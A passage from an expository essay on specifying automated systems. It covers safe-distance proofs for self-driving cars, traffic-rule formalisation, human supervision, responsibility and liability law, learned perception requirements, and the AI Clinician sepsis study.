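The proof that the rear car will never hit the front car repeats the same argument for each braking episode. The rear car starts at a safe distance, so the distance must become unsafe before a collision can happen. As soon as it does, the proper response begins, and the rear car brakes, after its response time, until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The safe-distance formula leaves just enough room for this. The car is then either at a safe distance or stationary, and the same reasoning applies to the next episode. The proof covers every speed and any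 number of braking episodes, and it does not depend on what the front vehicle looks like or when it was designed.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

Traffic law offers a ready-made set of general rules, but lawmakers wrote it for people. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe the rules as "fuzzy and not well defined". They translated a set of rules for dual carriageways into *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and evaluated the result on a public dataset. According to *TR2MTL* (2024), other researchers have manually formalised selected rules for intersections, interstates and overtaking. Engineers can then use a computer to search the formalised rules for conflicts, as *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes.

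*NeuroSTAR* describes a tool that automates the translation, and reports that it captured the necessary timing in 83.9% of the sections of Virginia law evaluated. With shorter names for the conditions, its version of the emergency-vehicle rule is:

**G**((*E* ∧ ¬*P*) → **F**(*Q* ∧ ((*Q* **U** *C*) ∨ **G** *Q*)))

**G** means "at every moment from now on", **F** means "at some moment from now on", and **U** means "until". *E* holds when an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, and *P* when an officer is directing traffic. *Q* holds when the car has stopped away from any junction, on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane. *C* holds when *E* has ended or an officer has taken over. So whenever an emergency vehicle approaches and no officer is directing traffic, the car must at some moment be stopped as *Q* describes and stay there until *C* holds.

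The exception for police officers fits into this formula, but **F** sets no deadline. A car could ignore an ambulance, leave it to squeeze past, and park on the shoulder ten minutes later, and it would still satisfy the formula because *C* would already hold by then. *TR2MTL* notes that linear temporal logic, the kind used here, is unsuitable for durations, whereas metric and signal temporal logic can express them. An engineer could use one of these to add a limit of, say, ten seconds, but she would have to choose the number herself because the rule as summarised doesn't include one.

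The German rule on following distance leaves a similar choice. It requires a gap that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses formalised rules to check the decisions of an automated car, applies a formula much like the one in RSS, but without acceleration during the response time. With the figures used above, it gives 20.1 metres instead of 26.9. Both formulas are reasonable definitions of a safe gap. Neither has a term for "generally", so engineers have to write any exceptions separately.

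### What the guarantees assume

A proof about following distance is a proof about a mathematical model of two cars. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what it takes to carry such a result over to a real system:

(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model *m* and the design data *x* satisfy the abstract guarantee *Ĝ*, and the assumption *A* holds for the whole configuration *u*, then the real system *w* in its environment *e* satisfies the real guarantee *G*. The assumption *A* plays the same role as the domain knowledge *K* in Zave and Jackson's scheme, and *K* was false at Warsaw.

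The RSS distance depends on several such assumptions. The front car must not brake harder than *b*ₓ or roll backwards, the rear car must manage at least *b*ᵣ, and the sensors must measure distance and speed correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof fails and there might be an accident. Suppose it brakes at 1 g instead of 0.7 g. The rear car would need 40.5 metres but has only 26.9, and in the formula's worst case it would hit the stationary front car at about 46 km/h. Koopman and colleagues note that better tyres or a falling boulder could make a front car stop harder than expected.

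Weak brakes on the rear car have an even larger effect. If the rear car can brake at only 0.3 g, the safe distance rises from 26.9 to 86.4 metres, and at 0.05 g, on ice, to 681.7 metres. If engineers assumed the worst everywhere, cars would leave gaps of more than half a kilometre even on a dry summer road, which other drivers would hardly tolerate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values, so somebody has to decide how unlikely an event must be before a car may ignore it. Koopman and colleagues would divide the operating domain into small regions with separate limits, but the car might then select the wrong region.

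Assumptions can also go unnoticed. The original RSS proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car, but the stated result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which the rear car has better brakes. Because the rear car starts braking later, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if it would otherwise have stopped well short of the front car's final position. With both cars at 25 m/s, the rear braking at 1 g and the front at 0.5 g, the original formula allows a gap of zero, but the corrected one requires 2.6 metres. The correction is small, but it concerns two cars in a single lane, the simplest case in RSS.

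Test specifications also contain assumptions. A pedestrian-crossing test in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) limits the pedestrian to 3.5 m/s, or 12.6 km/h. Someone sprinting for a bus can easily run faster, but the test will never generate a pedestrian moving at that speed.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and labelled each assumption with one or more topics. Of these labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, 8.5% sensing and perception, and 7.1% the environment and other agents. They conclude that researchers often leave their assumptions about perception unstated. Part of the imbalance may arise because the survey excluded research on human interaction, and some assumptions about perception were probably included in broader models.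 The imbalance is still worrying for driving, because a proof about distance gives little assurance if the car has measured the distance wrongly.

### Impossible, or impossible without assumptions?

Burton and colleagues are right that nobody can describe a city street completely, so the argument from complexity succeeds if completeness means a full description of the environment. But this doesn't rule out a complete specification of how the car should behave there. A rule that the car must never leave the car park would be complete but useless. RSS is a more useful example because it prescribes a response for every combination of speed and distance between two cars in a lane, as long as its assumptions hold.

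A defender of the argument could rightly object that this only moves the problem. Engineers no longer have to ask whether they have thought of every situation, but they have to ask whether their assumptions are true, and an open context can make a true assumption false after release. The change is still worth making, because a single limit on the front car's braking covers boulders, new tyres and causes nobody has imagined, and engineers can investigate one stated limit far more easily than an endless list. They may also be able to estimate how often something unforeseen will cause the limit to be exceeded. They cannot be certain that the limit will hold because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede, a rear car cannot know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake.

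A specification for a car that anyone would want to use can be complete only with assumptions, and only relative to a stated goal. In RSS, the goal is that the car should never *cause* an accident. Even if every assumption holds, that goal does not cover the woman who steps out on a red light, too late for the car to stop, so RSS does not promise enough for people who want a car that doesn't hit her.

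## What changes when a decision passes from a person to the system?

Lawmakers can leave traffic rules incomplete because drivers fill in the gaps. When a system takes over the driving, its engineers have to supply what the driver used to add. According to Burton and colleagues, some of the functions that pass to the system have always needed human interpretation, ethical judgement and lawful behaviour. Engineers rarely have a written description of these to start from, because drivers learn them largely from experience.

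### What people supply without being told

*A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses a flight that Edwin Hutchins studied in a Boeing 727 simulator with three pilots. An air traffic controller told the crew to contact the next control centre on radio frequency 132.8. Pilots read such instructions back to the controller, but the captain, who was handling the radio, said nothing. Two and a half seconds after the controller finished, the first officer looked at the captain, who looked back, puzzled. The first officer said, "Thirty two eight." The captain repeated the number as a question, both colleagues confirmed it, and he read it back to the controller. Half a minute later he missed the end of another instruction, to climb quickly, and the first officer supplied that too.

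The first officer noticed that something expected had not happened and prompted the captain with a glance. An engineer who wanted a computer to do the same would have to specify how long a silence is too long, when a silence is deliberate, and how to prompt a captain without distracting him. Bengler and colleagues attribute the crew's success to shared training and a shared language that includes gestures and looks. Airlines write down part of this, such as the readback itself, but the first officer's glance depended on understanding what the readback was for.

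Drivers also have a sense of what rules are for, and they use it to decide when a rule is defeating its own purpose.

### A van beside a solid line

The obstacle in the earlier example, which a car can pass only by crossing a solid line, might be a parked delivery van. A solid centre line usually marks a stretch where overtaking is dangerous, often because drivers can't see far enough ahead. If the road beyond the van is straight and empty, waiting behind it protects nobody. A human driver sees this, checks for traffic and goes round. On a blind bend she would probably wait, or creep forward until she could see.

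Some countries have written this exception into their rules. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. This makes the manoeuvre lawful, but engineers still have most of their work to do, because the last car in a queue at a red light is stationary too. An automated car that pulled out to pass it could meet oncoming traffic with no gap to return to. A person can tell a parked van from a queuing one by its open rear doors or empty driver's seat, without being given a list of signs to look for. Engineers have to write that list for the car, or train a network to recognise the difference, and decide how long the car should wait when it can't tell.

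They also need a number for "clear". Suppose the car spends 32 metres in the opposite lane at 20 km/h, which takes just under six seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in that time, so the road must be free of oncoming traffic for 112 metres, before any safety margin. If the oncoming car is travelling at 70 km/h, the distance rises to 144 metres. A human driver judges this by eye, sometimes badly, but doesn't have to state a threshold in advance.

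A motorcycle might also appear when the car is halfway past the van. The car can brake and stay in the wrong lane, reverse, or accelerate and finish the manoeuvre. Burton and colleagues point out that without a backup driver, the specification has to define what the system should do in every situation, even when it may be unable to reach a completely safe state. Stopping behind the van, the obvious fallback, still risks the rear-end collision mentioned earlier.

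Where the law makes no exception, somebody also has to decide whether the car may break it. A human driver makes that decision once, for herself, and is responsible for it, while engineers who let the car cross the line make it for every car they sell and for roads they have never seen. They therefore have good reason to be more cautious than she is, but a rule that the car must never cross could leave it stuck for as long as the van is there.

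### Advice, supervision and full delegation

How much engineers have to specify depends on how much of the decision they hand over to the system. Burton and colleagues describe a spectrum from systems that only advise to systems that decide and act. Supervised driving falls in between.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the specification has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides and acts | What to recommend, and what the person needs in order to judge it |
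| Supervised control | Watches and corrects | How the system acts, and how the person supervises it |
| Unsupervised control | Nothing during operation | How the system acts in every situation, including its own failures |

Even when a system only gives advice, which a person can reject if it makes no sense, the person may exercise little judgement of her own. Burton and colleagues describe a dilemma with the program that advises on sepsis. If the doctor works out her own opinion first, the advice saves her little effort, and if she accepts it without doing so, it is no longer advice. This is a little too stark, since a second opinion can be useful when it differs from the first, but it describes a busy person well. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, give the example of someone piloting an uncrewed aircraft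 who has a split second to decide whether to strike a target. The decision is formally hers, but she relies heavily on the system's recommendation because she has no time to reach her own.

When a system operates without supervision, people have to exercise their judgement beforehand, when they decide whether to put it into operation. *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), a University of York blog post by John McDermid, distinguishes systems that are safe once they switch off from those that have to keep working until they reach a state of minimum risk. A stock exchange, for example, can suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. A car may need only a few tens of seconds to pull over, but a ship may need several days to reach port, and throughout that time its software has to cope with whatever has gone wrong.

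Burton and colleagues add that a car without a driver needs more reliable components, because nobody can simply deactivate the system when a part fails. Manufacturers therefore often keep a person in a supervising role, at least during testing. That person still has the judgement the specification lacks, but supervising is a different job from driving.

### Supervision is a new task

A driver constantly acts and sees the results, while a supervisor mostly watches a system that is working properly. She has to notice the rare moment when it isn't, understand why, and respond. The instruction "Watch the road and intervene if necessary" is as vague as "drive considerately". If engineers specify nothing more, they have moved part of the semantic gap from the car's specification to the supervisor's.

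To specify the task properly, designers need to say who is responsible for what. Burton and McDermid describe an approach that identifies, for each function, whether the human, the system or both carry it out, who monitors it and who ensures that it is safe. In a car with a lane-keeping assistant, the system steers and the driver monitors the steering. If a camera also monitors the driver, the driver and the system are checking each other, and the specification has to say what happens when both checks fail. Bengler and colleagues would have designers also specify what information the human needs, how critical it is and how quickly it must be communicated.

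Timing alone can determine whether a person can supervise the system. Suppose a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to put down her book, look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. If the car is travelling at 120 km/h and its sensors first detect a stationary lorry at 200 metres, it will reach the lorry in six seconds and has to respond without her. By contrast, it can warn her well before it reaches the end of its operational design domain, because a map shows where that is. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to any real system.

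Burton and McDermid give four conditions for a human to override a system effectively, drawing on McDermid's post.

- *Understanding.* She has to know the system's limits, the consequences of acting or not acting, and any ethical issues. A driver who doesn't know that her car ignores the red X above a motorway lane has no reason to watch for one.
- *Time.* She needs long enough to evaluate all this before the harm occurs.
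- *Independent information.* She needs a source of knowledge other than the system she is checking. A driver can look through the windscreen, but a remote operator may see only what the car's own cameras show, and if glare hides a cyclist from the cameras, it hides the cyclist from the operator too.
- *Practised skill.* She has to be able to carry out the action, even if she now rarely does.

The post warns that without independent information, human control may be "illusory", with the person clicking "OK" each time the system proposes something. It contrasts this with a judge who receives a computer's recommendation on a prison sentence but can consult case law herself. Even with independent information, a person may not judge independently. Burton and McDermid mention confirmation bias, which could lead an operator to approve a recommendation without properly evaluating it.

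The last condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. Suppose a system needs correcting once in 500 hours and its driver spends 300 hours a year in the car. She will have to intervene about once every 20 months. If engineers improve the system so that it needs correcting a tenth as often, she will have to intervene about once every 17 years, and may never have done it before. The improved system is still much safer overall, provided that she was not the only protection against the remaining errors. Burton and McDermid suggest that company policy or regulation could require people to rehearse critical interventions, like a fire drill. This seems practical for professional operators, but it is hard to imagine most private car owners doing it.

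Engineers can also create confusion by giving the system more ability to adjust itself. If a lane-keeping assistant switches off when the road markings fade and the driver misses the signal, she thinks the car is still steering when it has handed control back to her. Engineers call this *mode confusion*. Burton and McDermid would limit such self-adjustment where a person supervises closely, and allow more of it where close supervision is impossible. Limiting it has a drawback, because self-adjustment may also protect the car from conditions the driver hasn't noticed.

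A supervisor may meet all four conditions and still fail to act, because people stop checking a system that nearly always works. This is called *automation complacency*. McDermid's post cites evidence that people may be unable to sustain their concentration and may be unwilling to override technology they have learned to trust, but it gives no figures, and Burton and colleagues' warning about over-reliance by doctors is a prediction. Designers cannot learn from either work how many drivers would miss a failure after an hour of uneventful driving. The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which the safety driver was distracted, shows that a supervisor can fail when it matters, but not how often. Designers who count on a supervisor to catch a given share of failures should therefore have to show, by testing the people who will do the job, that they catch that share at the end of a long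 shift as well as at the start.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the car crosses the solid line to pass the van and injures a motorcyclist. If a person had been driving, we would ask her what she meant to do and what she could see. If she pulled out on a blind bend, she would deserve blame. When the system makes the decision, it is less clear whom to ask.

Philosophers since Aristotle have generally held that people deserve blame only if they meet two conditions, which Burton and colleagues apply to automated systems:

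- The *control condition* requires that the person had relevant control over the action, so that it reflected her intentions.
- The *epistemic condition*, or knowledge condition, requires that she had relevant knowledge of the action and its likely consequences.

A passenger asleep in the back seat meets neither condition. The manufacturer's engineers are more involved, since they built the car that pulled out, but they may never have formed an intention about vans on bends and may have been unable to predict what the car would do. Burton and colleagues call this a *responsibility gap*, in which people helped to cause the harm but none had the kind of control that would make them morally accountable for it. The semantic gap is one of its sources. If engineers can't fully state their intentions, the car's behaviour may not reflect them, in which case the engineers don't meet the control condition.

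In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) trace the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias and divide the problem into loss of control over "what" a system does and over "how" it does it. For example, engineers decide that a car should be able to overtake, but they may not understand how it will use that ability. Porter and colleagues concede that delegating always leaves some gap, because a human assistant can also act against one's wishes, but they argue that autonomous systems widen it substantially. If a system keeps learning after release, it may even be difficult to tell whether the original design or the later learning was at fault.

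However, ignorance is not always an excuse, because people can be to blame for failing to find out, as Burton and colleagues and Porter and colleagues both note. An engineer who never considered parked vans could hardly plead that she didn't know what the car would do. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than the set of things nobody foresaw, because it excludes those that people should have looked for.

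### Deciding the boundary cases in advance

Burton and colleagues propose to narrow the responsibility gap with reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgements and principles. If the engineers have deliberately decided how the car should treat the van, the car's behaviour reflects their intention and they have thought about the consequences, so both conditions are easier to meet.

In the procedure, a simulator first searches for *boundary scenarios*, which lie at the edges of what people expect of the system. The search uses a definition of risk, such as a high likelihood of harm whatever the system does. A team that includes engineers, people who know city driving and perhaps a lawyer then judges how the car should behave in each scenario. Suppose they agree that it should go round the van on a straight, empty road. This conflicts with the principle that the car always obeys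 the line, so they amend it to allow crossing when the obstacle is stationary and the road is clear for 150 metres. The simulator replays the scene with a bend that hides everything beyond 60 metres, and under the amended principle the car waits. Some of the team find waiting acceptable for a minute but not for an hour. They might let the car creep forward, ask a remote operator to look, or keep the car off that road altogether. The cases they settle become reference situations for checking the system's behaviour.

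Burton and colleagues expect this to filter out the Trolley Problem, the best-known dilemma in machine ethics, in which a driver must choose between killing five people and killing one. They consider it a poor guide to design because engineers would try to avoid such situations through cautious, predictive driving, and because the thought experiment removes the context that real decisions depend on. The solid line is a more useful case because it arises on ordinary streets.

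Burton and colleagues attach three cautions to their proposal. It does not address responsibility for what happens after the design phase, such as a bad repair. The design team needs firm deadlines, or the technology will change before the members agree. Regulators would ideally oversee the process, but most have never done this. Burton and colleagues want competent moral judges who will not gain personally from any particular specification, yet they place these judges in the design team, where most people's salaries depend on selling the product. Outside members would help if the company had to publish its reasons for overruling them.

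Suppose, though, that the motorcyclist had been riding on the pavement and swerved into the road, a scenario that neither the team nor its simulator produced. The procedure then does not directly establish who is responsible.

### Can roles fill the gap?

One objection is that people can be responsible for an accident without having foreseen it. We already hold people responsible for doing their jobs. A building inspector who skips a floor is responsible for the crack she missed, even if she didn't know it was there. Similarly, we could give each person who builds, sells or runs an automated car a set of duties, and ask after an accident who neglected theirs.

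*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) develops this idea for safety engineering. It distinguishes *role responsibility*, the duties attached to a job, from causal, legal and moral responsibility. In one example, engineers train a road-sign classifier on a collection of more than 100,000 images. The collection's curators never meant it for safety-critical use, and some labels are wrong. A car later misses a stop sign and crashes, partly because of a bad label. The curators helped to cause the crash, but it is unclear whether they deserve any blame. The engineers could not have checked every image by hand, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that the classifier would miss that sign. But the engineers had a duty to choose suitable data, and we might blame them for neglecting it.

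The example supports the objection, because the engineers' duty didn't depend on foreseeing the crash. A safety case can therefore name the people responsible for each safeguard before anything goes wrong. Ordinary hazard analysis may leave some of them out. A standard diagram of the safeguards in the Tempe crash, drawn by Ryan Conmy and colleagues, explicitly showed the developer, the safety driver and the emergency services, but not the regulators, whom the accident investigators had also linked to the crash.

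British lawmakers have taken a similar approach to criminal responsibility. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company is responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for its driving while it is driving itself. That person still has other duties, including taking over when the car properly signals them to. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

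The objection is weaker where duties haven't been defined, because no one can neglect a duty that doesn't exist. Ryan Conmy and colleagues note that engineers lack established guidance for machine-learning components, so it may be unclear what a diligent engineer should have done. Large organisations also face the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that it can be difficult, even in principle, to say who was responsible for it. Both problems are reasons to define duties better, but neither shows that a role can't carry responsibility for something unforeseen.

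That leaves the case in which everyone did their job well and the motorcyclist was still hurt. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for this, as with some accidents involving human drivers. Even then, the law can require someone who did nothing wrong to pay the motorcyclist's medical bills.

### The liability gap

Burton and colleagues explain the *liability gap* by comparing an employee with a machine under the law of England and Wales. If a company's van driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the company even if it chose, trained and monitored the driver perfectly. This *vicarious liability* depends on the driver having committed a legal wrong, which a machine can't do because it is not a legal person. If the company replaces the driver with an automated system that does the same thing, the cyclist loses that claim and has to show that the company itself was negligent, or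 sue the manufacturer.

A claim against the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 needs no proof of negligence, but the injured person has to prove that the product was defective. Burton and colleagues doubt that the Act covers software supplied without a physical medium. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, as it could in a system that changes through learning or updates. For road vehicles, Parliament partly solved the problem with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer liable to the victim. The 2018 Act does not help someone injured by another kind of system, such as a hospital delivery robot.

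The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), changes the rules for manufacturers more broadly. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. As of October 2026, the old rules still govern new cars. Products already on the market by the changeover stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

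The directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It may also have to disclose evidence to a claimant with a plausible case. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the court must presume what she cannot prove once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption.

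The legal test of a defect also bears on the semantic gap. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The manufacturer's specification does not set that standard, so a car could meet its specification and still be legally defective. If it pulled out on a blind bend, for example, it could be defective because it violated an unwritten expectation that it would not.

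Two defences limit the manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements, and a company whose car caused a rear-end collision by obeying the solid line might try to rely on that. Nor is it liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The company can't use this second defence merely because its own engineers failed to think of a scenario. But if no one could have discovered the behaviour, the victim may have no claim under the directive.

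The directive also leaves largely unchanged the difference between a company's liability for an employee and its liability for a system. Burton and colleagues argue that stronger claims against manufacturers don't remove a company's incentive to replace its drivers, because the company still avoids the liability it would have had for a person. They propose making the company liable for the system's behaviour as if the system were an employee. The cyclist could then claim from the company that put the van on the road, without having to show whether the design, the training data or a later update had made the van swerve.

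## Does machine learning close the gap?

People recognise a pedestrian at a glance, but they can't write down rules that pick one out from the pixel values of a camera image. Machine learning avoids the need for such rules. Engineers collect examples of right answers, or define a score for good results, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function until it fits the examples or earns a high score. The approach is also attractive for tasks beyond perception. Engineers who struggle to list the signs that a van is parked could instead collect thousands of recordings of drivers passing one, and hope that the recordings contain those signs.

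Burton and colleagues accept that machine learning looks like a convenient solution to the semantic gap, but they describe a "no free lunch" effect. Engineers no longer have to derive a specification of the intended behaviour, but they have to show that the learned behaviour meets the intention. As part of this argument, they discuss the pedestrian whose probability fell from 83% to 26% between two nearly identical frames. A programmer who found that fault in handwritten rules could look for the rule responsible, but a neural network's decision depends on a huge number of learned values that mean little individually.

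Using a trained network instead of a written rule can still be worthwhile, because an engineer can at least test the network on photographs, whereas nobody has a usable rule for recognizing pedestrians to test. How worthwhile it is depends on how much of the intended functionality the training captures.

### Examples as a specification

Engineers specify learned components "by means of data", as Rueß and Burton put it. Each labelled image gives the correct output for one input, and training has to determine the outputs for all other inputs. To cover the inputs evenly, engineers could describe the surroundings by *n* yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, and collect images for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty features give more than a million combinations. Rueß and Burton consider this prohibitively expensive for many environments, although cheaper approximations exist. Rare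 combinations therefore get few or no images, and the network's behaviour in those conditions depends on how it happens to generalise.

The labels leave things out too. Somebody has to decide whether a person on a poster, a child in a pram or a man pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. The instructions for the people who draw the boxes are a small written specification, with the gaps that specifications usually have. A box around a woman on the kerb also doesn't show whether she is going to cross.

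The *loss function* assigns a number to each error so that training can reduce the average. A common choice for classification is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For the pedestrian, the loss is 0.19 in the first frame and 1.35 in the second. The formula has no term for distance, speed or the preceding frame, so missing a pedestrian 15 metres ahead adds the same loss as missing one 80 metres ahead.

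### Two detectors, both 95% accurate

The consequences show up in a small invented test. Two detectors process the same 1,000 images, each of which contains one pedestrian:

| Distance to pedestrian | Images | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 250 | 0 | 20 |
| 20–40 m | 250 | 2 | 15 |
| 40–60 m | 250 | 10 | 10 |
| 60–80 m | 250 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

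Detectors A and B both find 95% of the pedestrians, but within 40 metres A misses 0.4% and B misses 7%. A car at 50 km/h can stop gently for someone it detects at 40 metres, so most of A's misses, which are farther away, do no harm. Average accuracy therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two.

Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 recorded approaches to a pedestrian standing in the lane, 40 metres away at the start. Each recording lasts two seconds, at ten frames a second. Detector C misses one frame in every approach. Detector D misses all 20 frames in five approaches and none in the other 95. Both miss 100 of the 2,000 frames, so both again detect the pedestrian in 95% of frames. A missed frame delays C by a tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1.4 metres. In D's five bad approaches, the car covers 28 metres before it detects anything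 and another 7 while it responds. It then has 5 metres left, and even if it brakes at 8 m/s², it is still travelling at nearly 40 km/h when it hits the pedestrian.

D's misses are correlated, because whatever hides a person in one frame, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, usually hides her in the next. If the misses were independent, 20 in a row would have a probability of 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶.

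An engineer who knows all this can give nearby pedestrians more weight in the loss, or penalise consecutive misses. Both repairs are sensible, but each requires her to know that part of the specification is missing and to add it by hand.

### Requirements for a learned component

Rueß and Burton suggest a way to find out which errors matter, by working backwards from the safety of the whole car:

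(∀*x* ∈ *S*) *perception*(*x*) ∈ *wp*(*controller*)(*S*)

*S* is still the safety envelope. *wp*(*controller*)(*S*), the "weakest precondition", is the set of all scene models from which the controller is certain to keep the car inside *S*. The perception software must produce one of these models whenever the car is in a safe state. A model that puts the pedestrian at 38 metres instead of 40 would probably qualify, but a model that omits her would not once she is close enough that the car has to brake. This condition distinguishes A from B, which average accuracy could not do.

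Proving it for a real network is harder. Rueß and Burton mention in a footnote that the two halves of the condition are in different languages, since *x* belongs to the environment and the output belongs to the computer's model of it. A proof would therefore need a formal description of which streets contain a pedestrian and how they look to the camera. Engineers used a network because they had no such description. Rueß and Burton describe their ideas as initial and still in need of testing on real systems.

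Engineers can specify some properties without describing pedestrians. For example, they can require the network to give the same label to every image within a small distance *ε* of a given image. A network that switches from "pedestrian" to "road sign" after an imperceptible change violates this requirement. But a network that labeled every image "road sign" would satisfy it, so the requirement can only supplement the examples.

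In December 2024, ISO published guidance on such requirements for the car industry. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, complements the standards on malfunctions and on intended functionality. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full international standard. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for a learned component from those for the vehicle. They also specify, build, check and maintain each data set, which has its own requirements on matters such as completeness and label quality. The safety argument then needs evidence about both the data and the trained model.

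For detector D, a useful model requirement would limit the number of consecutive misses within 40 metres. A useful data requirement would specify enough complete approaches to test that limit, which single images can't do. Both are clearly better than a single accuracy figure, but people have to write them explicitly, and they can do so only if they have thought of runs of misses.

### The AI Clinician

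People can label nearly every image correctly for a pedestrian detector, but in intensive care they often can't say what the right answer is, so a reward has to replace the labels. In *reinforcement learning*, a program searches for the actions that lead to the highest total reward over time, without being told which action was right at each step.

The AI Clinician, the program that advises on sepsis, works in this way. A team from Imperial College London and several American institutions introduced it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They started from the records of 17,083 admissions to the intensive care units of a Boston hospital and proceeded as follows:

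1. They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps, and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and fluid balance.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a *state*, and the program treats everyone in it as the same patient.
3. They divided the doses of fluids and of vasopressors into five levels each, starting from none, which makes 25 possible actions.
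4. They counted what happened next. If doctors took some action 200 times in a state, and 50 of those patients then moved to a particular other state, the probability of that move is 25%. The team left out moves that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive 90 days after admission and −100 for one who had died, with nothing in between.
6. An algorithm then found, for each state, the action with the highest expected reward.

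A patient with probability *p* of surviving has an expected reward of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. An 80% chance of survival is worth 60 points and an 85% chance is worth 70, so the program recommends the action that it associates with 85%. (It also discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay, which this calculation ignores.)

The recommendation is *memoryless*, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Two patients may have the same readings this afternoon even though one has been recovering since the morning and the other has been getting steadily worse. The program can distinguish them only by running totals such as fluid balance, but a doctor would be unlikely to treat them the same way.

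### "Treat the patient" and the reward

Ninety-day survival is a thoughtful choice of reward. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) point to evidence that treatments aimed at better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can end in worse survival, so rewarding normal blood pressure, an obvious alternative, might not help patients survive. They write that senior doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

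Rewarding survival still leaves out much of what doctors try to achieve. The reward is the same 100 points whether a patient recovers completely or survives with ruined kidneys. For some dying patients, doctors stop aiming for survival and withdraw treatment. The team sensibly excluded these patients from the data, because otherwise the program would have learned from decisions that served a different purpose. But the reward has no term for this change of purpose, so someone at the bedside has to notice when the program's goal no longer applies.

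The available data also shaped the reward. The second database, which the team used to test the program, did not record survival at 90 days, so they used death in hospital instead, which counts a patient who goes home and dies a week later as a success.

The 48 variables are also incomplete. Burton and colleagues note that electronic records miss some fluid losses, and that the program could recommend more fluid when any doctor can see that the patient is already "waterlogged".

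### A score calculated from old records

No doctor had followed the program's advice in the 2018 study, so the team had to infer what would have happened from records of patients treated without it. The results were impressive at first sight. On 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, the team estimated the value of the program's decisions at 84.5 points and that of the doctors' decisions at 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the program's recommendations. The program would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas doctors gave them 17% of the time.

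Their method, *weighted importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the program would have. At each step, the calculation divides the probability that the program would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors chose it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios. Since the program recommends one action for each state, a single step with a different action would reduce the weight to zero. The team therefore assumed that the program chose its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 the remaining 1%. If doctors were evenly split between the recommended action and one other, each step on which they chose the other would still cut the patient's weight by a factor of about 1,200. An average record in the Boston data has about 14 steps, so the score depends mostly on patients whose doctors' actions matched the program's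 recommendations at nearly every step.

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out an odd result in the original figures. In most of the 500 models the team had built, a policy of giving no drugs to anybody scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method evaluates such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They added that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's own score, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

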